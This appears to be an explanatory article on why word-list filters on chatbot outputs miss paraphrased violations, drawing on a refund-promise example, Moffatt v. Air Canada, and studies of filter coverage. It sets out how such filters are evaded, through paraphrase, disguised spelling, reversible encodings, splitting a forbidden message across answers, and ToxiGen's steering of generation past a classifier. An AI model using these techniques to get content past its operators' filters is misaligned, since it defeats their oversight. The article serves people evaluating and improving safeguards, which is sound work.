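# How paraphrase defeats word lists that guard generative model outputs

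## What does a word list on a model's output check, and what is it meant to stop?

A lexical blocklist, or word list, is a set of words, phrases or patterns that a program looks for in a text to decide whether to block, alter or flag it. Companies that run generative language models, the systems behind chatbots, often check every answer against such a list before a reader sees it. Word lists are fast and inexpensive, and anyone who opens one can work out why the program blocked a particular answer.

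The owner of a list, however, usually wants to stop the model from expressing a certain meaning. A shop, for example, does not want its chatbot to promise refunds that the staff have not approved, but it has no objection to the word "refund", which the chatbot needs every day. The chatbot can make such a promise in many ways, some of which share no words with any list the shop is likely to write.

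### How a model writes, and how a program matches

A language model writes in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token $i$ with score $z_i$ the probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. There is nearly always more than one way to continue a text. In an example from Microsoft (2023), "The cat climbed up the ___", the words "tree", "roof" and "wall" might together have about 90% of the probability.

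The simplest check searches the output for an exact string of characters, so "pet" matches "pet" but also "carpet" and "competition". To avoid these accidental matches, a program can match entries only as whole words. The chatbot supplier Ingenious AI does this in its *Denied words* filter, where the entry "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography" or "encrypt". However, a whole-word entry doesn't cover its own inflections, so "refund" does not match "refunded".

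A word list can catch inflections by using stems, which match any word that begins with them. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, though it was used to clean a pool of model answers for an experiment, not to guard a live chatbot. The filter removed any answer with a word beginning in "harm", "deceiv", "secret", "plot" or one of a couple of dozen similar entries. These stems match "harmful" and "deceiving", but also "harmony" and "secretary". The researchers also had a language model read each question and answer, and kept only the answers that passed this check as well.

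Regular expressions, a small formal language for describing strings, are more flexible still because they allow alternatives, optional parts and gaps. The expression `will (get|receive) (a|your) refund` matches four phrases, and longer expressions can match thousands.

Before checking text against the list, a program can normalise it, for instance by putting everything in lower case, deleting punctuation inside words and replacing look-alike characters such as a zero used for the letter "o". This deals with disguised spelling, where a listed word appears with altered characters, spacing or case. If a chatbot writes "r.e.f.u.n.d", a program can often recover the listed word "refund". A paraphrase makes the same commitment in the same context but in different words, so it leaves no listed word to recover.

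### Lists in use

The large cloud providers all sell word lists as a standard feature. Microsoft lets Azure customers apply a list to a model's completions, to users' prompts, or to both. A list holds up to 10,000 terms of up to 1,000 characters each, and the customer marks each term as an exact match or a regular expression. In its documentation, Microsoft presents the list as a supplement for terms specific to the customer's business and expects its trained content filters to suffice for most moderation. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a narrower tool, with exact matching only and entries of at most three words. AWS recommends it for profanity, offensive content and the names of competitors or products. Most promises are longer than three words, so an AWS customer who wanted to list them could enter only fragments. Google Cloud's *Agent settings*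 describes a list of banned phrases that makes the generation fail if one appears in the prompt or the response.

Apple's lists show what a large company actually chose to block. In 2025 the developer BlueFalconHD published *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, a repository of the safety files that Apple ships in encrypted form for the generative features of its devices, along with the script for decrypting them. The files include lists of phrases and regular expressions to reject. Some entries are slurs, but others are neutral phrases. In the forum thread *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, tibpoe pointed out that the American list for suggested email replies bans "white people" and "black americans", and that the Danish list bans the same phrases in Danish. The American list therefore rejects a reply containing "white people" whether the reply is vile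 or innocent.

The repository is good evidence that such lists exist and of what they contain, but it gives no figures for how often they match or how much they miss. Apple also has other protections. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a session for developers, Apple's engineers explain that trained guardrails check both the model's input and its output. They compare the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes should not line up. For a trivia game that should avoid controversial subjects, they suggest extra instructions or a deny list of keywords. They add that developers who know machine learning can train a classifier "for a more robust solution".

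### What a program does with a match

A program can respond to a match in three ways, and the choice affects which paraphrases reach the reader.

When a model's output contains listed wording, the filter can block the text. AWS's filter replaces a blocked response with a message the customer wrote in advance, or, if the customer prefers, only reports the match and lets the text through. Microsoft's filter cuts the completion off when a match occurs. Answers that contain no listed wording go out unchanged.

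When a draft matches the list, the program can have the model try again. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and 40% of the model's drafts promise a refund in listed words, 20% promise one in unlisted words, and 40% make no promise. If the program discards each flagged draft and draws a new one under the same conditions, only the last two kinds reach the customer, in the same proportion to each other as before. Paraphrased promises therefore rise from 20% to 33% of the answers, although promises overall fall from 60% to 33%. In general, if a share $h$ of the drafts matches the list, retrying makes every unmatched text $1/(1-h)$ times as likely.

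Finally, the program can forbid tokens while the model is writing by changing their scores before the softmax step. vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, has a "bad words" component that sets a token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. OpenAI lets customers add a bias as low as −100 to a token's score, which multiplies the token's odds by $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The forbidden token's probability passes to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. If "tree" had 60% in the sentence about the cat, "roof" 20% and "wall" 10%, then forbidding "tree" raises "roof" to 50% and "wall" to 25%.

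OpenAI's examples show that a model can work around a banned word by using others. In an earlier version of its help page, OpenAI banned "time" after the words "Once upon a", which took two bans because the word with a space before it is a separate token. The model continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary". In another example, OpenAI discourages the word "pot" in a sentence about making soup, and notes that the response might include "saucepan" instead. Substitution is the desired result there, but it is a problem for a shop that bans "refund", because a model that has written "You will receive a full" can complete the promise just as well with "reimbursement". OpenAI also warns that a banned word can still appear with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens, and that a ban on part of a word can affect other words that contain the same part.

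### A shop assistant that must not promise refunds

A word list is meant to stop violations, which are outputs that make a forbidden commitment, whatever their wording. A commitment is an assertion, promise, offer, threat or endorsement that a reasonable reader would hold the text's speaker to. The reference judge is the person or model that reads outputs for meaning and decides which are violations.

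Take a shop whose chatbot may explain the returns policy but must not promise a customer a refund. The owner writes six patterns, all of which ignore case:

1. the exact string "money back"
2. the exact string "guarantee a refund"
3. the whole word "refunded"
4. the stem "reimburs…"
5. the regular expression `will (get|receive) (a|your) (full )?refund`
6. the regular expression `refund (is|has been) (approved|confirmed)`

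This is a sensible list that a careful person might write in ten minutes. The eight invented outputs below are each listed with the pattern they match and an interpretation of what they commit the shop to.

| Output | Pattern | Promises a refund? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You will receive a full refund." | 5 | Yes | Hit |
| "We will reimburse you for both pairs." | 4 | Yes | Hit |
| "Your money will be back by Friday." | None | Yes | Miss (paraphrase) |
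| "The £40 will be on your card again this week." | None | Yes | Miss (paraphrase) |
| "Yes, by Friday." (after the question "Will I get my money back?") | None | Yes | Miss (paraphrase) |
| "You will get your r.e.f.u.n.d today." | None; 5 after normalising | Yes | Miss, or hit after normalising |
| "We cannot guarantee a refund." | 2 | No | False alarm |
| "Your parcel reached our warehouse this morning." | None | No | Correctly passed |

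"Your money will be back by Friday" contains both words of the first pattern but passes because two other words separate "money" and "back". "Yes, by Friday" is harder to catch because it contains no word that a shop could ban. It is a promise only because of the question before it, so the definition of a paraphrase has to mention context. "We cannot guarantee a refund" is a false alarm, an output that the list flags although it makes no forbidden commitment. It is also exactly what the owner would like the chatbot to say.

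Coverage, or recall, is the share of violations that the list flags. Six of the eight outputs are violations and the list flags two of them, so its coverage is 2/6, or 33%. The gap is the share of violations that the list misses, which is one minus coverage, or 67%. If the program normalises the text first, it also catches the disguised spelling but still misses the other three violations, so coverage and gap are both 50%.

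The slip-through rate instead measures what share of the outputs that pass the list are violations. Without normalising, five outputs pass and four of them promise a refund, so the rate is 80%. With normalising, it is three out of four, or 75%. These rates are so high only because most of the eight examples are violations, whereas most answers in a real shop are about opening hours and shoe sizes. Suppose that 12 answers in 1,000 promise a refund, and that the list catches half of them and raises 10 false alarms. Then 984 answers pass, six of which are violations, so the slip-through rate is 0.6% even though the list misses half of the violations, a gap of 50%.

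In symbols, if $v$ is the share of all outputs that are violations, $c$ the coverage and $f$ the share of all outputs that are false alarms, the slip-through rate is

$$s = \frac{v(1-c)}{1 - vc - f}.$$

A low slip-through rate can therefore mean that the list catches most promises or that the model seldom makes them. Someone who reads a few hundred unflagged answers and finds almost nothing wrong has learned something useful about the chatbot but little about the list.

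A list's coverage also depends on the model's outputs. The same six patterns would have high coverage for a model that habitually writes "You will receive a full refund" and low coverage for one that tends to write "We'll put this right". Any coverage figure needs to come with the model, the set of prompts and the degree of pressure. Pressure means anything that pushes the model away from listed wording, such as an instruction, a user's effort or a penalty in training. Outputs are unprompted if nobody has asked the model to avoid the listed words or to produce a violation.

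### Why the meaning is what counts: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company can have to answer for more than what its chatbot states in so many words, as the best-known case on the point shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications made after the journey. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated this policy correctly, but an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

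In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found all of this proven. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The airline was liable even though another page had the correct information, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

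The only contract argument was Air Canada's defence, which relied on terms in its tariff. The airline did not supply the text of those terms, so Rivers found the defence unproven. Rivers treated the chatbot's answer as a false assertion on which a customer reasonably relied, not as a promise that the airline had to keep, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

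The decision has limited weight as law. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and it may not have been a generative model. But Rivers asked whether the words were misleading and whether a customer could reasonably rely on them. That test depends on what the words mean, and it would apply in the same way to a generated answer.

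None of the shop's six patterns matches the passage that Rivers quotes from the chatbot. The passage contains the word "refund" once, in the name of the airline's "Ticket Refund Application form". A list with the bare word "refund" would have flagged the answer, along with every correct answer that sent a customer to the same form. The phrase "or have already travelled" did the most to mislead Moffatt, but an airline could not block that phrase without also stopping its chatbot from explaining that people who have already travelled cannot apply.

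## Why can a list not name every way of saying the same thing?

When a promise gets past the list, the shop's owner can sometimes add a pattern to catch it. "We'll credit you with the full price" gets through only because the list lacks the word "credit", which the owner can add in a few seconds. Other promises do not depend on any particular word, so the owner has nothing useful to add.

### Ways for a promise to escape

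"Credit" is a synonym here, meaning much the same as a word on the list. Synonyms are the easiest paraphrases for a list to cover, but adding "credit" would also flag every mention of a credit card.

A paraphrase can keep a listed word and change the syntax around it. The shop's patterns miss "A full refund is on its way to you" because they match "refund" only after "will get" or "will receive", or before "approved" or "confirmed". A looser regular expression that allows any text between "refund" and "you" would match this promise, but it would also match the refusal "A refund is not something we can offer you".

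A description tells the customer what will happen without naming it, as in "By Friday your bank balance will look as if you had never bought the shoes." All of these words are ordinary, so the owner would have to foresee the whole idea to catch the sentence.

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without stating. The listener works it out by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful and relevant. For example, if a customer writes "I need that £40 for Saturday's train" and the chatbot answers "You can go ahead and book the train", the answer doesn't mention the money, but a reasonable reader would conclude that it will arrive in time. A speaker can also cancel an implicature. If the chatbot adds "though I can't say whether we'll refund the shoes", it no longer implies that promise, even though the words about the train haven't changed.

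Finally, a commitment may be clear only from the context, as it was in "Yes, by Friday". A bare "Yes" could answer either "Will I get my money back?" or "Are you open on Sunday?" A program that looks only at the output receives the same three letters both times, so it has to block both answers or neither. A longer list doesn't change this, and neither does any other check that ignores the question.

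### How many wordings one promise has

Even a plain promise has more wordings than anyone would list. The table breaks "We will send the £40 back to your card by Friday" into five parts and gives a few interchangeable wordings for each.

| Part | Wordings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | We will / We'll / We are going to / We're going to | 4 |
| Verb | send / pay / transfer | 3 |
| Amount | the £40 / your £40 / the full £40 / the whole £40 / all £40 | 5 |
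| Destination | back to your card / back to the same card / back to the card you used | 3 |
| Date | by Friday / by the end of Friday / no later than Friday / on or before Friday | 4 |

These make 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 720 sentences, or 1,440 if the date can also come first. None matches any of the shop's six patterns.

The large number is not a problem in itself. If part $i$ has $n_i$ wordings, the number of sentences is the product $n_1 n_2 \cdots n_k$, but a regular expression needs only the sum, $n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k$. Here 19 alternatives cover all 720 sentences. The difficulty lies in the wordings that the owner did not think of. Suppose the expression includes the wording of part $i$ in a share $q_i$ of the model's promises, and that the parts vary independently. Its coverage is then

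$$c = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_k.$$

If a list contains 90% of the wordings for each of five parts of a promise, it covers 0.9⁵, or 59%, of their combinations. At 80% per part, it covers 33%. Even these figures count only promises with the same five-part structure and leave out descriptions and implicatures.

Research on translation gives some idea of how many ways there are to word a sentence. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) wanted to score machine translations against all the correct translations of a sentence instead of the usual handful. Their annotators typed alternative English wordings for short phrases and combined these into longer ones, which produced a network where every path from start to end is a complete translation. When two annotators had worked on the same sentence, a program could also mix their phrases. In one example this produced "the approval level was practically zero",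 which neither annotator's network contained.

The annotators built networks of translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, and spent two to two and a half hours on each. The median network by one annotator contained 1.5 million translations for Arabic and 5.2 million for Chinese. When all the annotators' phrases were combined, the medians rose to 210 billion and 850 billion. Some of these translations, each a path through the network, are bad English. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the 1,836 paths closest to actual translations. For 90% of those paths, at least one speaker judged the English grammatical.

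Even so, the networks did not contain every translation that people produced independently. On average, an independent translation differed from the nearest path by 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese, or very roughly five and eight words in a 24-word sentence. About half of the differences were small, such as an optional "the", "this" for "that", or a variant spelling. Adding a third annotator's work changed the distances by at most one percentage point, so more work of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

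These figures measure distance, not the share of translations missing from the networks. Some differences may also arise because translators understood the original differently. A chatbot's promise is usually shorter than 24 words and has fewer wordings, but the chatbot's owner is unlikely to spend two hours on each sentence.

### How few of the wordings people think of

Several studies of computer commands and searches examine how well people can guess the words others will use. They apply only by analogy to word lists that check model output, with the list's owner in the role of the command designer or searcher.

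Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words that people spontaneously choose for things they want from a computer. In each of five areas, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 7% to 18%, and notes that people who want to remove a file might try "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit" or "trash". If a designer accepts only one favourite word, most new users will therefore try a different one. Longer lists help considerably, but Brennan reports that even 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match only to about 80%.

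Furnas and colleagues, quoted in Durusau's *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"* (2010), write that designers "have almost always underestimated the problem" and supplied far too few alternatives. One model probably varies its words less than a crowd of people does, which would make a list easier to write. Still, the list's owner has to guess which words the model will use, and the owner's own vocabulary is an unreliable guide.

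King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, tested this kind of guessing. They told 43 people, mostly politics students at a highly selective college, about a set of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The participants could look at a sample of the posts, and had to list keywords that would pick out only those about Obamacare, the American health insurance reform. The median participant listed eight words. Together they listed 149 different words, 66% of which were each listed by only one person. No two people wrote the same list. In a second task, about the bombing of the Boston Marathon, the median was seven words, and 59% of the words were each listed by only one person.

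Nearly all of the words were recognisably about the topic, so the participants knew them but did not think of them. King and colleagues connect this with the well-supported psychological finding that seeing more than a few members of a set makes it harder to recall the rest. If that holds for refund promises too, an owner looking at six patterns will find it harder to think of a seventh. Reading the chatbot's answers and marking the promises should work better, because people are much better at recognising a suitable word than at recalling it. The annotators in the translation study seem to have benefited in a similar way. Among those who worked from an English translation of a Chinese sentence, those who also saw three other translations built a median of 7.8 billion paths, compared with 170 million for the rest.

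The omissions also affected which posts the participants' lists retrieved. King and colleagues used each person's Boston keywords to collect posts, then measured how positive or negative the posts were. Some lists retrieved very negative posts, while others retrieved fairly positive ones because they included words people used to express community spirit. A shop's list might likewise catch the chatbot's blunt promises but miss the warm, apologetic ones, giving the owner a false picture of how the chatbot makes promises.

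Evidence that people overrate their own lists comes from a lawsuit. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a company using a searchable collection of almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches for words and combinations of words. They revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

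Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had not returned but that seemed likely to hold relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. For the 40 requests that the researchers scored, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, ranging from 3% to 79%. The true figures may be lower, because the samples covered only part of the collection. On five requests, the lawyers also ran their own searches. They found 15% of the relevant documents and the paralegals found 11%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

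The lawyers had little reason to suspect any of this. On average, 79% of the documents in a set of search results were relevant, so the results looked good, and the lawyers didn't see the documents the search had missed. Similarly, an owner who reads only the blocked answers doesn't see the ones the list failed to block.

The missed documents include real examples of nearly every way that wording can escape a list. One search looked for documents about an accident using that word. People who discussed the event critically tended to call it an "accident", but those involved preferred "difficulty" or "unfortunate situation", so the search was most likely to miss documents by the people with the most to hide. Other writers relied on context, referring to "the subject of your last letter", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". For another request, the paralegals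 had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that retrieved further relevant documents. For a third, Blair and Maron added 44 terms to the original four. A device known as "trap correction" was elsewhere called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours on that search and stopped because they ran out of time.

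The 20% figure comes from lawyers' searches for subjects rather than commitments in long documents by many authors, so it is not an estimate for chatbots. But the gap between what the lawyers had found and what they believed they had found does carry over.

King and colleagues are more hopeful about keywords in one respect, writing that a user can reach any level of accuracy by putting enough effort into refining a query. For a fixed collection this is nearly true, since some combination of terms will pick out almost any set of documents. Blair and Maron accept the principle, but compare it to selling someone a combination lock and leaving the buyer to find the combination. Guarding a chatbot with a word list is harder than either kind of search, because the list has to match answers that the model has not written yet.

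### What the bare word "refund" would cost

The owner could block every answer that contains "refund" instead of guessing at phrases. This entry would make four of the shop's six patterns redundant, but it would also block correct statements of policy, such as "Refunds go to the card you paid with" and "We do not give refunds on sale items".

Take the earlier example of 1,000 answers, of which 12 promise a refund. The list caught six of these promises and raised 10 false alarms. Suppose the word "refund" appears in three of the six promises it missed and in 110 harmless answers it let through.

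| | Six patterns | Six patterns and "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| Promises caught, out of 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Coverage | 50% | 75% |
| False alarms | 10 | 120 |
| Share of flagged answers that are promises | 38% | 7% |
| Slip-through rate | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The new entry stops three more promises but also blocks 110 good answers, or about 37 for each promise. In general, if an entry catches $a$ more violations and causes $b$ more false alarms, it is worth adding when a missed violation does more than $b/a$ times as much harm as a false alarm. The shop would probably not add the entry to stop promises of a £40 refund, but 37 needless apologies might be acceptable to stop a threat of violence. The owner should also check who receives those apologies, since false alarms can fall heavily on minority writers.

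Adding synonyms has a similar drawback, because most words have several uses. Brennan reports that, in an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time.

The owner can reduce false alarms by narrowing the entry, such as by requiring "refund" and "will" in the same sentence, but every extra condition also excludes some promises. Blair and Maron calculate this effect for searches. Suppose a searcher has a 0.6 probability of thinking of one useful word and 0.5 of thinking of another, and the words have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 of appearing in a relevant document. If these events are independent, a search that requires both words finds the document with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 13%. With five required words and every probability set to 0.7, the figure falls to 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Related words tend to occur together,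 so the real loss is usually smaller. The lawyers still often combined four or five terms in their searches, because many single words would have returned more than 10,000 documents.

Adding exceptions to the list can also let promises through. If the owner tells the program to ignore "refund" after "cannot", it correctly allows "We cannot guarantee a refund". But it also allows "We cannot leave you without a refund", which is a promise.

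### An argument that no filter can be perfect

Better lists and better kinds of filter can improve the trade-off. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that these improvements have a limit, and that no filter on a model's output can reliably enforce a ban on a meaning.

Constraints on a model's output can be semantic, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities, or syntactic, such as a ban on a given set of slurs. A word list enforces a syntactic constraint, which a program can always check.

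Part of the argument concerns computer programs, which language models can also write. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. So no filter could correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and real outputs have limited length. It also does not directly apply to a promise in plain English.

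Their other result does cover texts of limited length. It rests on these premises:

1. The ban is not trivial, so the filter has to permit some texts and forbid others.
2. If a text is forbidden, so is any reversible rewriting of it, provided the recipient can undo the rewriting.
3. The model can apply such a rewriting to its output when a user tells it to.
4. The filter sees only the output, and does not know which rewritings the recipient can undo.

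The simplest form of the proof takes a permitted text, A, and a forbidden text, B. A reversible rewriting swaps A and B and leaves every other text unchanged. By the third premise, the model may have started with B and rewritten it as A. By the fourth, the filter cannot rule out that the recipient can turn A back into B. The second premise then requires the filter to forbid A, which contradicts the assumption that A is permitted. The filter must therefore permit every text or none.

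The second premise is reasonable. If two people have agreed that a remark about the weather stands for a promise, the remark is a promise between them. The third was doubtful when the paper came out. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models do not always follow such instructions correctly, but they expected that a model with tools such as a code interpreter could.

The fourth premise is more open to question, because the proof concludes from it that the filter must block a text whenever the recipient might be able to decode it. That follows only if the filter is allowed no mistakes. A filter that is allowed a few can consider how likely the hidden meaning is. When a customer has asked about a parcel, "Your parcel reached our warehouse this morning" is almost certainly about a parcel. The proof also applies to a careful human who reads each output without seeing the conversation, so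 it doesn't show a weakness specific to word lists. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not cover filters that read the user's messages along with the output. Such a filter could tell the "Yes" that promises a refund from the "Yes" about Sunday opening.

They also argue that people can build a forbidden output from permitted parts. A chatbot might say in one answer that the shop pays back every return it has accepted, and in a later answer that it has accepted this return. Together the answers promise a refund, but a filter that checks each one separately could reasonably pass both.

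Only measurements on real outputs can establish what share of violations a list misses in ordinary use. The theorem would hold whether a list caught every promise a particular chatbot makes or none of them.

### Where word lists work

A word list works well when its owner wants to block a particular string rather than a meaning, as with payment card numbers. These have a known range of lengths, and a program can calculate the last digit, called the check digit, from the others. A regular expression can find every run of digits of the right length, with or without spaces and hyphens, and testing the check digit then rules out about nine in ten of the runs that are not card numbers. Writing the number differently only disguises its spelling, which a program can often reverse.

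A list also works for fixed slogans. If the shop has agreed not to use a competitor's slogan, it can list the exact words, and a paraphrase does not matter because it is no longer the slogan. The code name of an unreleased product also suits a list, especially if it is an unusual word, but the list protects only the name. The chatbot could still reveal the product by describing it.

For such closed sets, the speed and transparency of lists matter a lot. King and colleagues note that mistakes are also easy to fix, because users only have to add or remove words.

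An owner can also restrict the model to a fixed set of approved texts. Glukhov and colleagues describe this as a very restrictive form of syntactic filter, which prevents unexpected outputs but makes the model less useful. The shop could do this for refunds alone, sending a paragraph written by staff whenever a customer asks about one. But the program would have to recognise the question, which customers can also word in many ways. Brennan mentions linguists who were building a system to answer questions in plain English. They listed 7,000 wordings of a single question about programmers who work for department managers.

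## How much abusive human writing do word lists miss?

Researchers have tested word lists mostly on human writing, such as game chat, tweets and comments on news sites. The violations in these texts are insults, threats and expressions of hatred rather than promises, and many of the writers know that a filter will check their words. The results apply to chatbots only by analogy, but they show how lists perform on thousands of texts that people have labelled for meaning.

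### Game chat and news comments

In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) tested CleanSpeak, a paid moderation product that matches text against keywords and regular expressions, on chat from three online games and comments from news sites. They also tested Google's Perspective and the open-source Detoxify, two classifiers that learned from labelled examples how to score text. For Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor, three annotators read each line and marked insults, hate, threats, spam and other toxic text. For Dota 2 and the news comments, the researchers adapted labels from earlier projects.

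| Source | Average words per line | Share of lines that are toxic | CleanSpeak's coverage | Perspective's coverage | Detoxify's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Six Siege | 3.2 | 32% | 29% | 24% | 30% |
| For Honor | 4.0 | 21% | 39% | 38% | 50% |
| Dota 2 | 2.4 | 24% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| News comments | 54.6 | 8% | 68% | 61% | 76% |

CleanSpeak therefore missed 71% of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege, 61% in For Honor and 32% in the news comments. Some of these misses come from a broad definition of toxicity. More than a third of the toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege were spam, which can consist of any words. Even if all of CleanSpeak's correct flags were on toxic lines other than spam, it would have caught only about 46% of those lines in Rainbow Six Siege and 44% in For Honor. These are upper limits, so it missed more than half of the other abuse in both games.

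The 3% for Dota 2 deserves little weight. The lines that CleanSpeak flagged in that game were toxic 29% of the time, barely more often than Dota 2 lines in general, and the lines that Perspective flagged were toxic only 11% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that game slang and very short lines caused the poor results. Slang would explain why the tools missed so many toxic lines, but not why they flagged lines almost at random. Mislabeled lines may be part of the reason, because the researchers had to split merged messages back into separate lines, and every line of an "implicitly toxic" message kept that label even if it was harmless on its own.

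Perspective and Detoxify did little better than the list in Rainbow Six Siege, so reading whole sentences was not enough by itself. Three or four words give any filter little information. The researchers' own model, ToxBuster, did much better after training on chat from the same games, with the earlier lines of the conversation as context. Its reported recall of 84% in Rainbow Six Siege can't be compared with the list's 29%, because the 84% is an average that includes harmless lines ToxBuster correctly passed. Its results for each category suggest that it put roughly 61% of the toxic lines in the right category.

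### Hate without swear words

How well a word list seems to work depends heavily on how researchers collect the hateful texts. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) compared the share of hateful texts that contained a swear word in several collections. The shares were 70% and 74% in two collections of tweets that other researchers had gathered by searching for offensive terms. The share was 28% in a random sample of messages from Gab, a social network with many far-right users, and 8% on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

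Testing a list on texts found with a similar list therefore overstates how much abuse the list catches. The fairest of these figures comes from the random sample from Gab, where a list of swear words would have missed 72% of the abusive posts. A moderator's list would probably miss fewer, since it could also include slurs and common threats.

For their own collection, ElSherief and colleagues started with 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and kept those that contained words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets that a classifier flagged as offensive and tweets that contained a term from either of two large word lists, NoSwear and Hatebase. Three paid workers read each tweet in a sample of the rest. Of the 19,112 tweets on which at least two workers agreed, about 31% were hateful.

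This figure is the share of tweets passing the filters that were hateful, and it is high because the tweets came from hate groups. It doesn't show what share of all the hateful tweets the filters missed, because nobody counted how many the word lists and the classifier had removed. The workers also found the task difficult, and all three agreed on only 46% of the tweets.

Most of the hate that remained was indirect. Research assistants confirmed 4,153 tweets as implicit hate and sorted them by type. About 35% presented white people as the real victims of racism, 28% praised hate groups or their power, and 25% spread stereotypes or misinformation. Some depended on very small words, such as the "and" in "I like him and he's white," which suggests that being white is a reason to like someone. A list could not reasonably ban anything in that sentence.

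In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) looked for the same kind of text in web pages used to train language models. They wrote short racist and nationalist statements and used a language model to calculate how likely each statement was to follow the text of each page. A high probability suggested that the page expressed similar views. After a word list had removed slurs and explicit content, this method removed a further 3.7% of the data.

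Most of those pages were probably harmless. People who labelled a sample found that 9.4% of the pages the method would remove were harmful, compared with 0.7% of those it would keep. The paper does not make clear whether these pages had already passed the word list, so neither percentage measures how often harmful pages get past the list.

A language model can also produce large amounts of hate without slurs. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half harmless. They gave the model examples of the kind of statement they wanted, added its best answers to the examples, and repeated the process. About 97% of the statements meant to be toxic contained no profanity or slur.

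For about 14,000 of the statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues also steered the model against a toxicity classifier. At each step, their program combined the language model's probability for a word with the classifier's probability for the text so far:

$$\text{score} = \lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the language model, $p_{\text{CLF}}$ is the classifier's probability for the label the researchers wanted, and both weights were 0.5. To produce hate that the classifier would miss, they gave the model toxic examples and rewarded text that the classifier labelled harmless. Human annotators were harder to fool, and labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples in a difficult subset as hate speech.

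The 97% figure shows that a model from 2020 could already express hatred towards all 13 groups in ways that a list of slurs would miss. It doesn't estimate how much a word list misses in ordinary use, because the researchers chose examples without slurs and asked for more like them.

### Which kinds of hate a filter catches

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has 29 tests, each for one way a text can be hateful or can look hateful without being so. One test consists of threats, for example, and another of hate phrased as a question. The researchers filled in templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" with the names of seven groups. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, leaving 2,563 hateful cases and 1,165 harmless ones.

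Röttger and colleagues tested four systems, including Perspective in December 2020 and a commercial service called SiftNinja in January 2021. SiftNinja flagged 50% of the hateful cases that used a slur, but only 9% of the hateful cases overall. It flagged none of the 140 that called a group "disgusting", "vile" or something similar. They don't say how SiftNinja worked, so it may not have been a word list, but these are the results one would expect from a short list of slurs. Perspective flagged 90% of the hateful cases. Both results are weak evidence about current moderation systems because they come from the services as they were then.

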